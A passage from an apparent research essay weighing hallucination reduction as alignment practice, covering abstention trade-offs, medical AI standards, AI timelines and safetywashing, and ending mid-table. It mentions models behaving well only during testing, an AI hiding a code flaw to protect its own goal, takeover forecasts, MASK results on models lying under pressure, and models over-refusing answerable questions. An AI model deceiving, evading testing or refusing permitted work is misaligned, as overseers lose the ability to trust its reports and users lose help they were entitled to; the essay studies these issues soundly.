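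There was also reason to doubt that more of the same training would be enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had tried to train a model to write stories without violence, and reported having to find and penalize about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. If every further halving takes thousands more, the rate may never reach zero. Penalizing one fault can also push a model toward another. If raters penalize unhelpful answers, for example, the model may bluff more. And a sufficiently capable system might behave well only during testing.

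This is good evidence that developers could not reliably control their models, but reducing hallucinations would not necessarily teach them how. If a company trains away each falsehood that users report, its chatbot will improve, but the company will have learned little about controlling a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

A commenter on Hilton's post similarly worried that standard methods might produce honest answers to well over 90% of questions, leading people to conclude that "the alignment problem is like 98% solved". Nearly all of the difficulty could lie in the remaining questions, those least like the training data. Hilton agreed that people might overestimate their progress, and said the value of the work could well depend on researchers avoiding such mistakes. The commenter then argued that a model that can withstand mischievous teenagers is only slightly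 better prepared for a future with much more advanced technology. Hilton replied that he planned to search for tasks that made the model state negligent falsehoods and then train it on them. The commenter still saw little value for alignment in simply adding difficult cases to the training data.

The commenter's concern is reasonable, because a low overall rate of falsehoods is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar questions. On such questions, Terven and colleagues' selector did no better than always abstaining. Work on truthfulness is therefore better practice for alignment if researchers test their models on questions that differ a lot from the training data.

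### Whether there is still time to practice

Practice is only useful if there is time to apply what it teaches. In his post and a later comment, Hilton lists five conditions under which work on truthful models compares well with other alignment research:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is around 10 to 40 years away.
- Developers build it with techniques that resemble modern deep learning.
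- AI improves gradually, without a sudden jump.
- Alignment doesn't require vastly more theoretical insight.
- Much of the danger comes from something other than AI systems seeking power, such as persuasion, deliberate misuse or social upheaval.

He wrote in early 2022, so the first condition puts transformative AI between about 2032 and 2062. Some prominent forecasts are now much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI could automate all white-collar work, so it would surely count as transformative.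 Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster among them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors, but they think any errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

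Others also expect rapid change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who gave Hilton feedback on his post, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that many others are skeptical.

If the early forecasts are right, Hilton's first condition fails because lessons from chatbots would have little time to influence the design of transformative AI. His third condition would be doubtful because certification bodies and gradually rising standards would also have little time to develop. But his second condition would likely hold, since a system that arrives within a year or two will probably resemble current ones.

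Another commenter on Hilton's post doubted that speed matters so much. If the leading developer is a few months ahead and uses each generation of AI to help train and supervise the next, the early generations have to be truthful, because an undetected falsehood could affect all the later ones. But slow progress might not help if the methods that make weak models truthful stop working on smarter ones.

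Short timelines thus strengthen the case for truthfulness in AI systems that do AI research, where people need accurate reports now, but weaken the case for using everyday chatbots as long-term practice. Lifland and colleagues, however, think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that the urgent task is to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s or later can still accept Hilton's argument largely as he made it.

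## The case for putting high-stakes uses first

A model that abstains more often withholds some right answers, and checking answers takes computing power that a developer could use for something else. Some people therefore think that effort and caution should depend on how much harm an error could do. On this view, correcting invented drug doses matters far more than correcting invented details in a story or a brainstorm. The EU's AI Act applies a similar principle, with stricter duties for high-risk uses. Evans and colleagues agree about the most dangerous uses, so the disagreement is mainly about everyday ones, where people who would put high stakes first would accept more falsehoods for now.

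### Sorting uses by two costs

The table sorts five uses by how serious an error would be and how hard it is to check for one, the two questions in consultant John D. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*. Cook discusses code and text-to-speech, and the other three uses are illustrations.

| Use | Cost of an error | Cost of checking | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story | Low | Low, since the writer reads it anyway | Let the model invent |
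| An AI-narrated audiobook | Usually low | Moderate, since someone has to listen to all of it | Check it if listeners expect high quality |
| Code for an experienced programmer | Depends on what the code does | Fairly low, since she could have written it herself | Let the model try, then test the result |
| A hypothesis for a laboratory | A wasted experiment | High, since the experiment is the check | Ask for many ideas, but verify the facts behind them |
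| A drug dose for a patient at home | Very high | High for the patient, low for a pharmacist | Answer only when almost certain, or refer her to the pharmacist |

The harm from an error and the effort of checking an answer can both change with the circumstances. Cook notes that people may be only mildly annoyed when a computer misreads an email aloud, but angry if they thought they were listening to a person. A developer can also reduce either the harm or the effort. For example, a chatbot that quotes the relevant line of a drug's official label makes its answer much easier to check.

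Without such help, people are bad at spotting errors. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer, either correct or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high, and the wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. They were more skeptical of medical answers than of the others, but those who also saw a confidence indicator were not significantly better at telling right from wrong on medical questions than on other topics. Participants only had to read a screenshot, so they might have done better if they had looked things up. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that users will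 catch a serious error just because the stakes are high.

### Where invention is wanted

An invented detail in a novel isn't a hallucination, since the model doesn't present it as fact. But making a model more factual might also make it less inventive. In 2023, the president of Jasper AI, which sells software for writing marketing material, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas they would never have had. In an Associated Press article on whether hallucinations can be fixed, O'Brien (2023) contrasts this with the view of Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in India who uses AI to invent recipes. Bagler wants new kinds of biryani, but one hallucinated ingredient could make a dish inedible. When he raised this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Altman replied that models would need to learn when people want creativity and when they want accuracy.

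There is some evidence that creativity and factual accuracy conflict inside a model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value, which removes its response to the particular prompt, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then did the same to the ten components that mattered most for creativity while the model answered factual questions. For several of the ten, accuracy rose far more than it did for components picked at random. But they measured only whether short answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to admit ignorance would write duller stories.

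The effect on creativity also depends on the method. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing ways of reducing hallucinations. When models questioned and revised their own drafts, their stories became about 2–8% more varied. Subtracting the predictions of a model's early layers from those of its later ones made stories about 2–8% less varied. Giving models relevant documents, which was tested only on programming problems, made little difference. The study measured variety in stories by counting distinct sequences of words, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would enjoy them. Still, the results are a reason for developers to choose their methods carefully, and they do little to justify leaving falsehoods alone.

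Creative work also contains statements that have to be true, so the stakes can differ between two sentences of the same answer. Banerjee and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes find useful hypotheses by linking ideas that seem unrelated. A model should be able to propose an unlikely link, but if it supports the link with an invented experiment, it may waste months of a laboratory's time. A marketing firm may likewise want a surprising angle but not a made-up statistic.

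### The commercial argument

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made a commercial argument for putting high-stakes uses first in September 2025, in response to OpenAI's work on hallucination. He argued that users would leave a consumer chatbot that declined 30% of their questions. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which is worth its cost only where errors are expensive. Companies would then have good reason to make a hospital's model more cautious, but little reason to do the same for a free chatbot.

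Whether a check is worth its computing cost depends on how much harm the errors do. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested compares two answers from the same model, and it takes three calls per question instead of one. Their scores for GPT-5, when the prompt stated no penalty, imply that the check cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions and right answers from 49 to 42. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents to the user and the two extra calls cost 2 cents per question. Over 100 questions, the check then costs $2 in computing and 70 cents in lost answers, and it prevents 30 errors. It is worthwhile if the average error does more than 9 cents of harm. A wrong drug dose clearly does that much, but a wrong crossword answer may not. On easier questions than SimpleQA's, the check might prevent only one error in 100, and that error would have to do at least $2 of harm.

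Methods that need less computation weaken this argument. OpenAI says that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. Terven and colleagues' confidence filter asks a model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, which takes much less computation than writing another answer. Training a model to abstain needn't add any computation when it answers. But these methods may catch fewer errors, so companies could still have reason to save the best checks for uses where mistakes would be serious.

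The 30% figure is much weaker than the argument about computing costs. It extrapolates from the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data, and there are several problems with this:

- The theorem covers only pretrained models, and a finished chatbot can look up facts that its training data lacked.
- OpenAI's 20% of birthdays is a hypothetical example. Nobody has measured the share for facts in general.
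- The theorem counts facts in training data, not questions from users. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 39% had recently used a chatbot for writing or editing and 35% for ideas, and few of those requests call for an obscure fact.
- How often a model should abstain depends on the error penalty, not only on what it doesn't know.

Xing's 30% is best read as a thought experiment about what would happen if a chatbot declined many questions, since the real figure could be lower or higher. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, and Terven and colleagues' small model, which had no access to search, declined about 70% of trivia questions even with their better method, but both tests are poor guides to everyday conversation.

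### Right answers lost to caution

How much a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions by abstaining as often as it usually does, and avoided 56 wrong ones. That is worthwhile whenever an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. Many everyday errors probably do at least that much harm, which weakens the case for tolerating guesses in everyday uses. Abstaining would be harder to justify on easier questions, where more of the guesses would be right.

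Other models are cautious about the wrong questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. A simple instruction to abstain can also make a model decline too often. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. For GPT-4o, this cut hallucinations from 30% to zero on a set of 50 questions, most of which called for abstention, but it also made the model decline one of the ten questions it could have answered.

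Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, give more direct evidence for matching caution to the stakes. They told six models from 2024 how right and wrong answers would be scored, and compared a single prompt with a three-step procedure in which the model answered, estimated its confidence and then decided whether to refuse. On high-stakes medical exam questions, where a wrong answer lost eight times what a right one gained, the procedure raised the average score from −0.57 to −0.16. When the stakes were low and a right answer gained eight times what a wrong one lost, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. At high stakes, however, four of the six models would still have scored better by refusing every question.

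### How people respond to refusals and doubt

Xing's prediction that users would leave depends on how much they dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people each rate 18 chatbot replies, some true, some false and, for most participants, some refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, with false answers in between, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Adding a short explanation to refusals, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

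But the refusals did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, even when it declined 22% of questions. This is limited evidence against Xing, because the participants were paid to finish, had not asked the questions themselves and could not switch to a rival. People who strongly dislike uncertainty did rate the refusing systems lower. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the customers most likely to leave a cautious chatbot may be the ones who most need it.

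Nahar and colleagues also found that people didn't consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. The refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the answers given were false in every condition. This design gave people no reason to see the refusals as caution, though Nahar and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to recognize it. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time.

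A chatbot can also give an answer and say how sure it is. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of people thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for finance and 42% for role-play and games. This ranking fits the case for putting high-stakes uses first. But 59% also thought it important for everyday matters such as recipes and trips, so most users don't want developers to ignore uncertainty there.

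In one experiment, people rated answers marked as high-confidence only 0.15 points more accurate than those marked as low-confidence. Learning whether an answer was right had a much larger effect. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. Interviews with eight users suggest why confidence labels may not work well. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while one assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

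Wording can have a larger effect on what people do. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. Across languages, they relied most on confidently worded replies. But hedging helps only if it makes people doubt the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted fewer answers when they were hedged but were no more accurate. Hedging is therefore unlikely to drive many users away, but it is a weak safeguard for someone asking about a drug dose.

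### One chatbot for every use

The main difficulty with putting high stakes first is that a general-purpose chatbot often can't determine what the stakes are. A novelist and a patient may type the same question about the maximum dose of labetalol. Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 1 point for 99 out of 100 people and 1,000 points for the other. If the chatbot could tell them apart, it could answer the 99 when its confidence was just over 50% and require 99.9% for the other. If it can't, the average penalty is about 11 points, and it should answer everyone only when its confidence is at least 92%.

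Developers can reduce this problem by sorting questions roughly. They could run an expensive check on every question about drug doses, including the novelist's, with little inconvenience to her. A chatbot could also ask users what they need the answer for. Some companies can offer different models to different customers, as Jasper did in 2023 when it suggested Anthropic's model to those who cared most about accuracy. Putting high-stakes uses first is easiest in a specialized product, such as a hospital's prescribing tool, and hardest in a chatbot that a patient uses at home.

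Training creates another difficulty because a model's habits affect all its uses. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Nahar and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to guess if people prefer false answers to refusals. If most of the ratings come from casual conversations, where a wrong answer does little harm, the model may still guess when someone asks about medicine. The shared components that Glazer and colleagues found suggest that developers may not be able to fully separate a model's behavior in casual conversations from its behavior in medical ones.

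Instructions can change how often a model guesses. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when Kalai and colleagues told it to. But most users never state a penalty for wrong answers, so the model's default behavior matters a great deal. It makes sense to spend the most on checking where errors are most harmful, but a general-purpose chatbot should still be cautious about facts unless the user asks it to guess or invent, because a patient may not know to ask for caution, while a novelist knows she wants invention and can ask for it.

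## The case for judging early systems by a different standard than expert professionals

A cautious chatbot can refer a patient who asks about a drug dose to a pharmacist, but this doesn't help a patient who can't reach one. Some people therefore think it is premature to hold a young technology to an expert's standard. They often run together three claims:

- People should judge a new system as they would judge a trainee.
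- They should compare it with the help they can actually get, not with an ideal expert.
- Waiting for a nearly perfect system does more harm than using an imperfect one.

Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, a trainee's advice may be worse than no advice, and a system may be better than the available help long after it stops being new.

### Judging a system like a trainee

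We don't expect medical students to treat patients alone. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) describes how students first observe, then work under direct supervision, then under looser supervision, and finally alone. It recommends giving AI independence in the same way, one task at a time. A chatbot may help a student practice taking a patient's history, but may be unsafe as her only source of feedback on how she talks to patients.

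In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing medical AI much as states license doctors. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a model would first have to pass "AI national board examinations" in specific skills, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited center. Its license would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Developers would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could suspend the license.

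Utah began a trial of graduated autonomy in January 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an AI agent made by the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. It renews only drugs the patient has already taken, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* adds that the list excludes narcotics and other risky drugs. According to Healthesystems, doctors check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy and those of the next 1,000 afterwards.

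In Doctronic's own data, its AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios's *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). But 250 patients are too few to rule out rare, serious errors. Even if the doctors found none, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, or about 0.25% if they found none in all 1,250 patients.

The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a prescription is not routine, because the patient's condition may have changed or laboratory work may be overdue. It also objects that trials like Utah's make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Bressman (2026) supports licensing medical AI, but in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* he calls the trial "a flawed regulatory playbook".

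An ordinary chatbot has even less supervision. A junior doctor can ask a senior colleague, who also checks her work, but someone at home who asks a chatbot about a drug has to check the answer himself, even though he asked because he didn't know it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thinks AI is already better than most interns. But he warns in Eastwood's *How to tap AI's potential while avoiding its pitfalls in the workplace* that once a model is good enough, people "fall asleep at the wheel" and stop checking its results.

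Another objection is that professional standards apply to everyone in the role, however new they are. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Taking five times the right dose harms a patient just as much when the prescriber is inexperienced. Hospitals deal with inexperience by keeping a qualified person responsible. In Britain, for example, a surgeon may ask a junior doctor to explain an operation and obtain the patient's consent, but remains responsible for the result. The comparison with trainees is therefore a good argument for giving a new system easier tasks and closer supervision, but a poor one for letting more errors reach the patient.

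### Comparing it with the help people can get

In *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023), a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Mollick proposed judging AI by whether the best system available at a particular time and place would solve a problem better than the best human who is able to help. An AI that is worse than a leading expert can meet this standard if the expert is too expensive, too busy or too far away.

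Mollick's main examples were starting a company and coaching a team. An experienced cofounder would be better than an AI, but is hard to find, and the wrong one can hurt the business. In 20 minutes, GPT-4 gave him ten business ideas, a working mock-up of a website for one of them, and criticism of it from the viewpoint of a high school teacher. Teams perform up to 25% better if they regularly review their work, but many rarely do, so he wrote a prompt that makes the AI lead the review. He had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in these two areas. He thought the risk was manageable because people still made the decisions.

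Mollick was more worried about education, health care and mental health, where many people have little access to experts. He didn't think that the AI of 2023 could do any of these "well or safely, yet". But he wrote that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody", and people were already asking chatbots for medical advice. He wanted professionals to find out quickly where the tools worked and where they failed. Otherwise, people might become so used to AI that they would ignore expert advice when it arrived. He was calling for research, not excusing errors, and his verdict on the models of 2023 is weak evidence about those of 2026.

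Critics of AI often don't compare it with the alternatives people actually have. AI in Society's *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) describes how they measure it against a fair, self-aware person who welcomes correction, though no such person exists. For the many students who get no feedback on their writing, the blog's question is whether a chatbot's comments are more useful than none.

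Sometimes, however, no advice is better than the best advice available. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9, and no answer scores 0. An answer is then worth having only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A neighbor who is right 80% of the time has an expected score of −1, and a chatbot that is right 85% of the time has an expected score of −0.5. Even if the neighbor is the best human available, and the chatbot is better still, the person asking would do better to ignore both. The required accuracy is lower when doing nothing is also dangerous, as with chest pain.

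The standard also helps decide only whether to use a system as it is. A chatbot that is better than nothing would be better still if it signaled when its answers were unreliable. This matters most to people with no doctor, for whom Mollick's argument is strongest, because nobody else is likely to correct a wrong answer.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", though he said it depends on the measure (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). His company sells these models, and few people would ask an average person about a drug interaction, so measured comparisons with doctors and lawyers are more useful. But his point about surprise matters even if the models make fewer errors, because an AI's mistake may turn up where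 nobody thinks to look, while people have some idea of how a tired colleague goes wrong and can watch for it.

A model can also repeat the same mistake with a huge number of people. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two women noted that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a systematic error by an AI could be catastrophic. Repetition also makes second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss 5% of cases independently, both will miss only one case in 400, but a model with the same error rate may miss the same one in 20 when asked twice. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of doctors, so it is especially valuable to find a model's errors early.

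### What waiting costs

The best-known argument against waiting comes from *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization. In one of its scenarios for the United States, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve as they cover more miles, become about 90% safer than the average human driver by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

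Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. They describe the choice as one between letting the cars on the road when they drive like teenagers and waiting until they drive like professionals.

Kalra thought the best time to put self-driving cars on sale was probably somewhere between when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect, because a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. On the figures above, if a backlash meant that the cars saved nobody, and waiting avoided it completely, the chance of one would have to exceed 47% to justify waiting. Kalra and Groves also pointed out that there was no accepted way to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Kalra's husband ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle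 company, but RAND states that this did not influence the work.

The argument applies less well to advice. The cars in RAND's analysis are safer than the average driver from the first day, so its result doesn't support releasing a chatbot whose advice is worse than what people would otherwise get, in the hope that it will improve.

The cars also improve because they gain experience on the road, where crashes are hard to miss. But someone who believes a language model's false statement may never learn that it was false, so more conversations don't necessarily show the developer which answers were wrong.

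Most importantly, a developer can release a chatbot now and make it answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, whereas the regulators in RAND's scenarios have to choose between imperfect cars now and better cars later. The harm caused by waiting is a reason to release a useful model, but it hardly justifies letting the model guess. The argument against waiting works better for new roles such as renewing prescriptions, where officials can choose to wait. Utah's officials say their trial will prevent gaps in patients' medication, and those gaps would continue during a delay.

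### Whether people demand more of machines than of humans

If people are unfairly strict with machines, a more lenient standard might correct a bias. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they accepted it, with half asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, which is how safe the cars are when they go on sale in RAND's early scenario.

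But distrust of machines explains only part of this. People were significantly more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine when both were 75% or 90% safer than average, but not when both were 10% or 50% safer. Overconfidence mattered more. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did, and people who rated their own driving higher demanded safer cars.

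Survey respondents also set strict demands for medical AI. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) told Swedish doctors and members of the public about a nurse who correctly refers 84 of 100 emergency patients with chest pain. The doctors wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups also wanted at most 50 false alarms per 100 patients who didn't need a referral, compared with the nurse's 66. As Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg in *AI must outperform physicians*, an AI can easily avoid missing anyone by calling everyone sick. But participants stated limits only for the AI, so they might want better nurses too. Fewer than half of the people contacted replied.

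*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll at a Danish hospital's morning conference, where 44 radiology staff accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans reading knee scans but only 6.8% from AI. A much larger German survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), found no consistent double standard. It randomly assigned 3,086 people to judge either an algorithm or a human expert on predictions such as whether an offender would commit another crime. People expected algorithms to get about 20–30% of cases wrong but would accept only 5–7%, and their demands on experts were similar. Those over 29 were slightly more tolerant of human errors, while younger people were more tolerant of the algorithm's.

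The closest test of the trainee comparison is an experiment by Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*. They showed 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and attributed it to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. The share who strongly agreed that the patient had given valid consent was 86% for the surgeon, 89% for the junior doctor and 63% for the app. People thus trusted the trainee as much as the expert, but trusted the app less. The comparison is imperfect because the app was available online for two weeks, while the doctors talked in person for ten minutes. People may also trust the app less partly because they expect a trainee to improve. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which patients felt that AI cannot learn from its mistakes the way humans do.

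*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when the human made nearly twice as much error.

People are far less strict in conversation with a chatbot, where mistakes are harder to see. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser and then answer again. In one experiment, an AI adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. In others, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Without this feedback, an AI that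 was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. The questions were deliberately hard, so people had little basis for judging the advice, but that is often true when someone asks for advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) also found that people rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, although neither kind changed how participants donated money. People therefore seem to set stricter standards when a survey shows them error rates than when a fluent chatbot gives them an answer. This weakens the case for relaxing formal standards, because users who can't see the errors are unlikely to enforce a standard themselves.

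### When the early stage ends

An early version of a product normally has few users, who know they are testing it. Utah's trial started with 250 patients. But more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to a 2025 figure that Jones and colleagues cite, and more than a billion people now use AI. Mollick observed in 2023 that a child in Uganda could use the same model as Goldman Sachs. A model's newness may explain its errors, but it doesn't limit the harm they do, because even a new model can advise more people in a day than a doctor does in a career.

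The number of users is a poor measure of maturity, though, because a popular system can still be unreliable. The licensing proposal suggests better markers. A system would leave the early stage for a particular task once it had passed a predefined test and kept its error rate low across enough supervised cases to reveal rare failures. Another marker is who is liable. Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and the hospital are liable while a license is restricted or the task is risky, and the developer becomes liable as the system gains autonomy in safer tasks. A company that sells a system to work unsupervised is in effect claiming that its training is over, so it can't reasonably ask for the system to be judged as a trainee.

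By these markers, the same model might be past the early stage for drafting emails but not for renewing prescriptions. Developers also release new models every few months, and if each one counted as an early system, the early stage would never end. Annual retesting avoids this if each new version must do at least as well as the one it replaces.

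## Whether confident falsehoods are the right target for alignment research

Someone can think that hallucinations do serious harm and still doubt that alignment researchers should work on them. A company whose chatbot invents court cases may lose customers, so it already has good reason to pay for a fix. A researcher who worries most about people losing control of very capable AI may do more good by working on a problem that companies neglect.

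### Why skeptics would leave the problem to companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), they write that fixing hallucinations would be "quite lucrative" and that many people are working on it. They add that whether the fix proves easy "doesn't matter much to our argument either way", because someone will eventually build more reliable AI.

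Reducing confident falsehoods could even bring the danger from powerful AI closer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that designing a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Unreliability could therefore be the last obstacle to much more powerful AI, though Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether it is.

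The dangers that worry skeptics most also don't come from ignorance. An AI that hides a flaw in its code to protect a goal of its own knows the flaw is there. Teaching it to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays would not stop it from hiding the flaw, and greater knowledge might make its lies more convincing.

The commercial argument is strong for errors that customers notice, such as invented court cases. Evans and colleagues pointed out that it is weaker for other errors.

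### Whether truthfulness tests measure general ability

Skeptics also suspect that progress on truthfulness is ordinary AI progress under a safety label. The distinction between capabilities and safety matters to anyone deciding where to spend a limited safety budget, but not everyone accepts it. In Semaphore's *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?* (2023), a software developer called it counterproductive, arguing that the goal should be to build safety into ever more capable systems.

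Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such disputes by measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using the weighting that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability score. For calibration tests, they used accuracy on a broad knowledge test instead of the capability score.

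| Measure | What a good result means | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Brier score | Its probabilities are close to what turns out to be true | 0.96 |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy test | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. TruthfulQA therefore ranked these models much as another such test would have, and a company could have raised its score by training a larger model and advertised the result as progress on safety.

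Calibration error and the Brier score both measure calibration, but the Brier score also improves when a model knows more. Suppose one model assigns 50% confidence to each of its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, while another assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second.

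The charge of safetywashing is therefore fair for work that only helps models answer more questions correctly, but much weaker for work on calibration and abstention. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini without getting more answers right, so greater knowledge can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues themselves list the claim that truthfulness is "generic capabilities research" among several "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides. They also warn that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark a good safety test. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 70B, are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

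### Lies, mistakes and guesses

A year later, many of the same researchers built the MASK benchmark, which separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. In the main results, no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, and in most of the remaining cases the models were evasive or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its statements had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's classifications about 84% of the time, which suggests that the benchmark does detect lies. Larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, which supports the skeptics.

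The benchmark also shows how guesses differ from lies. The table applies the benchmark's rules to a model that tells a user Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Case | Answers when asked neutrally | How MASK treats it |
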